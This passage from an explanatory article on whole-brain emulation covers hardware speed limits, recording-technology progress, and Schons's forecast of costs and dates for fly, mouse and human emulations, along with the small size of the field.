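Extra processors would be more useful for running more copies of an emulation than for speeding up a single one. On a machine like LineShine, checking that every spike has arrived takes at least 16 microseconds per step. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, this alone would limit an emulation to about six times the speed of a living brain, however many processors it had. If the nodes needed to exchange spikes only once a millisecond, the limit would be about 60 times that speed.

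Cannell reached a similar conclusion about AI. He estimated that about 1,000 GPUs could hold a brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at roughly the speed of a brain, using a megawatt. The GPUs would read each connection strength once and use it for every copy. His figure allows less than a byte per synapse, which leaves no room for the addresses an emulation would need. Sharing memory would also be harder for emulations, because their synapses would change differently as each learned from its own experiences.

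### What comes last, and when

Schons says computer speed is not what limits brain emulation, and cites the unfinished worm models as evidence. The central problem is getting the data needed to set each neuron's parameters. A mouse-scale model with the simplest neurons would need only about 20 GPUs, but nobody has the wiring data or the recordings to build an accurate one.

In the 1980s, electrodes could record about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Optical methods can now record a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second, a 20,000-fold improvement. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many as today. At the average pace of the past 40 years, reaching that rate would take about another 55 years.

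Schons doesn't expect researchers to wait that long. He thinks they will increasingly infer how neurons behave from the structure and molecules of preserved tissue, though he calls this approach speculative. Even then, he expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals.

His forecast has three stages:

| Emulation | Cost | Date | Possible error |
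|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | Within three to eight years | – |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, but his margin for error allows for a delay until the late 2090s. Sandberg's median estimate of 2064 falls within that range, even though hardware usually arrived last in his model. The Allen Institute's estimate of a few decades is compatible with both.

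Schons's dates depend on money and people the field does not yet have. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and no more than about 5,000 even counting neighbouring areas. One aim of their report was to attract more people, so Schons and his co-authors have some reason to present the goal as achievable. But a field this small could move much faster if it received a small share of the money now going into AI.

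To build an emulation that learns, modellers need the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, and more data of the kinds researchers already collect may not reveal them. Mapping a brain destroys it, so no one can scan the same brain again a day later. Experiments on cells in a dish can follow the changes for longer, but the cells may not behave as they would in a living brain. Faster computers could help researchers test possible rules, but they would still need to check each rule against living tissue.
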